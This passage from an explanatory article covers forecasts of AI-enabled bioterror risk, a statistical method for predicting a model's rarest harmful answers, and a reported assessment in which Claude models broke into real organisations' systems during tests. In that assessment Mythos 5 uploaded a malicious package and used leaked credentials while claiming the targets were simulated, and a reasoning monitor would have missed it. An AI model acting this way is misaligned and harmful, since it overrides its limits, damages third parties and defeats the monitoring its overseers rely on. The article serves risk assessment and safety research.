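The estimates also varied widely around the median. A quarter of the 77 put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high.

Nobody can check these forecasts before 2028, but the laboratory trial provided an early test of the forecasters. The median participant predicted that 12% of novices would finish the core tasks with the internet alone and 27% with AI. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Virologists were the least accurate, with median predictions of 30% and 40%. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest with 8% and 16%. When 65 of the participants learned the results, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median estimate fell only to 0.2%.

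Parry and colleagues also asked people to estimate the risk if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without. The median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If all the risk came from novices like these, a fivefold rise in their success should have made the risk five times as high. The estimates would fit a case where about a third of the risk came from such novices and the rest, from accidents, experts or states, stayed the same (2/3 + 5 × 1/3 = 2.3). Nobody gave that breakdown, but it shows why risk can rise by a smaller factor than novices' success.

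In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimated the risk of a narrower threat, an epidemic started by one to five people, by combining estimates of its components. Righetti modeled a hypothetical AI system that enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps with planning. All figures assume no new safeguards, and the brackets give 90% ranges.

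| | Yearly chance without this AI | Yearly chance with it |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti's estimate | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Median of 11 reviewers | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |

The estimated increase in risk, a factor of about six or seven, is probably more reliable than the estimates of the risk itself. Much of the uncertainty is about things common to both columns, such as how many people would ever attempt an attack. Doubling that number doubles both figures and leaves their ratio unchanged. The overlap between the ranges in each row therefore doesn't mean that the AI might make no difference.

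Righetti's increase amounts to about 12,000 expected deaths a year, which he values at roughly $100 billion, the level of damage that OpenAI's safety policy defines as severe harm. The calculation therefore links a possible trial result to a company's own threshold. The reliability of this link is disputed. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) argues that a confident answer about biological risk needs both a sound threat model and a robust way of testing it.

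### Forecasting a model's worst response

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, puts a different, directly measurable kind of risk on the y-axis. A model that gives no dangerous answers to 1,000 test queries may still give some when the public sends it billions. The paper forecasts that risk from the small test.

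The researchers measure each query's elicitation probability p, the chance that the model gives the unwanted response to that query. One query that the model nearly always refuses might have a p of one in a million, and another a p of one in a thousand. This difference is useful even if neither query has yet produced a bad answer. The researchers then ask how high the largest p will be as the number of queries grows.

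They convert p into a score, s = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs, shows that under fairly general conditions the top of a large sample follows one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel, in which very high scores become exponentially rarer:

log P(score > s) ≈ b − c·s

They fit the constants b and c to the ten highest scores in the test. Among n queries, the top score should be close to the level that one query in n exceeds. Setting the probability to 1/n gives

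s(n) ≈ (log n + b) / c

Every tenfold increase in queries therefore adds the same amount to the top score. In terms of p, it multiplies −log p by a constant. If that constant were one half, for example, the riskiest query would develop like this:

| Number of queries | Chance that the riskiest one gets the unwanted response |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 3% |
| 100,000 | 18% |
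| 1,000,000 | 42% |

A tester who sent each of the first 1,000 queries once would probably see nothing wrong, but the trend between the first two rows already suggests a problem.

The researchers tested the Gumbel method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast how risky the riskiest of up to 90,000 queries would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave false reassurance by underestimating the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method.

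A harmful answer can also become likely when no single query is likely to produce one. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one is 63%. Jones and colleagues forecast this combined chance as well, and the Gumbel method was again more accurate than the bell curve.

The method assumes that future queries resemble the test queries, but real attackers change their approach when one fails. Most of the tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses other wordings of the same information. The researchers checked full answers only on a smaller scale. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would mean extrapolating over six orders of magnitude, and the researchers tested at most three. Since the x-axis is the number of queries to an existing model,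 the curve can't predict how the next model will behave.

### Ability without inclination

Jones and colleagues also used their method on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being shut down. These measure inclination, which no capability score contains. When the model itself is the actor, the formula becomes

expected harm = opportunities × P(the model tries) × P(no safeguard stops it) × P(it succeeds) × damage

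A capability benchmark bears mainly on the fourth term.

An assessment that Anthropic published in September 2026 shows how much factors other than capability matter. In four incidents, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. They had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. It repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated, despite clear evidence that they weren't. When researchers replayed parts of the incident with stronger hints that the targets were real, it usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

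An internal research model of roughly equal ability also broke into outside accounts, but stopped as soon as it identified them as real. Stopping may have been luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. If those rates carried over to real systems and everything else were equal, Mythos 5 would do about 2.7 times as much harm as a newer model with the same benchmark scores. Anthropic is cautious about assuming that the rates carry over, and says its pre-release tests did not detect misalignment this severe.

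The outcome also depended partly on safeguards. The models ran without the filters that Anthropic puts on its public products, as is normal in such tests. Claude Fable 5's filters would have blocked the three incidents that the company studied in depth. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it concluded from the reasoning that the targets were simulated.

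For misuse, the equivalent question is whether people can access the model's abilities. Both cyber studies assumed that attackers had full access, because people could still bypass the safeguards of leading models. The epidemic survey shows how much this assumption can matter. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. For the same level of capability, the estimate fell to 0.4% with protections against jailbreaks and a legal duty on DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

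Risk also depends on defenders. If an AI model doubles an attacker's chance of success and better security halves it, the risk stays the same even though the benchmark score has gone up. The nine cyber risk models leave out improvements in defense, partly because Murray and colleagues expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders do.

### False precision

Multiplying guesses can produce a number that looks far more certain than it is. A reader who sees "1.5%" in a headline won't see the 200-fold spread of opinion behind such figures. Righetti notes that experts using similar models of nuclear terrorism have reached vastly different conclusions, and that such attacks are so rare that forecasters have almost no past results to check their estimates against. Many specialists therefore recommend combining rough numbers with a written account of the threat.

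But a company that avoids these estimates still has to assume something about risk. Suppose it will add safeguards when a model scores 60% on some benchmark, and that these safeguards cost $50 million a year and would prevent half of the harm. The company is acting as if the expected harm reaches about $100 million a year at a score of 60%. If it believed the figure was $1 million, it would be wasting money, and if it believed the figure was $10 billion, it should have acted much earlier. A threshold on loss or training compute involves the same kind of assumption. Writing the number down lets other people see which part they disagree with, as happened in the argument over hacking exercises.

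This is a good reason to make estimates, but it doesn't make them accurate. The range is usually more useful than the middle figure. Righetti's 90% range with advanced AI runs from 0.15% to 13% a year. A government that would act on any risk above 0.1% can decide now, because the whole range is higher than that, but one that would act only above 1% can't, because Righetti's central estimate is right at that threshold. The second government can't resolve this with more careful arithmetic, but it might with better evidence about how many people would attempt an attack or whether models can get them through the step that stops them today.
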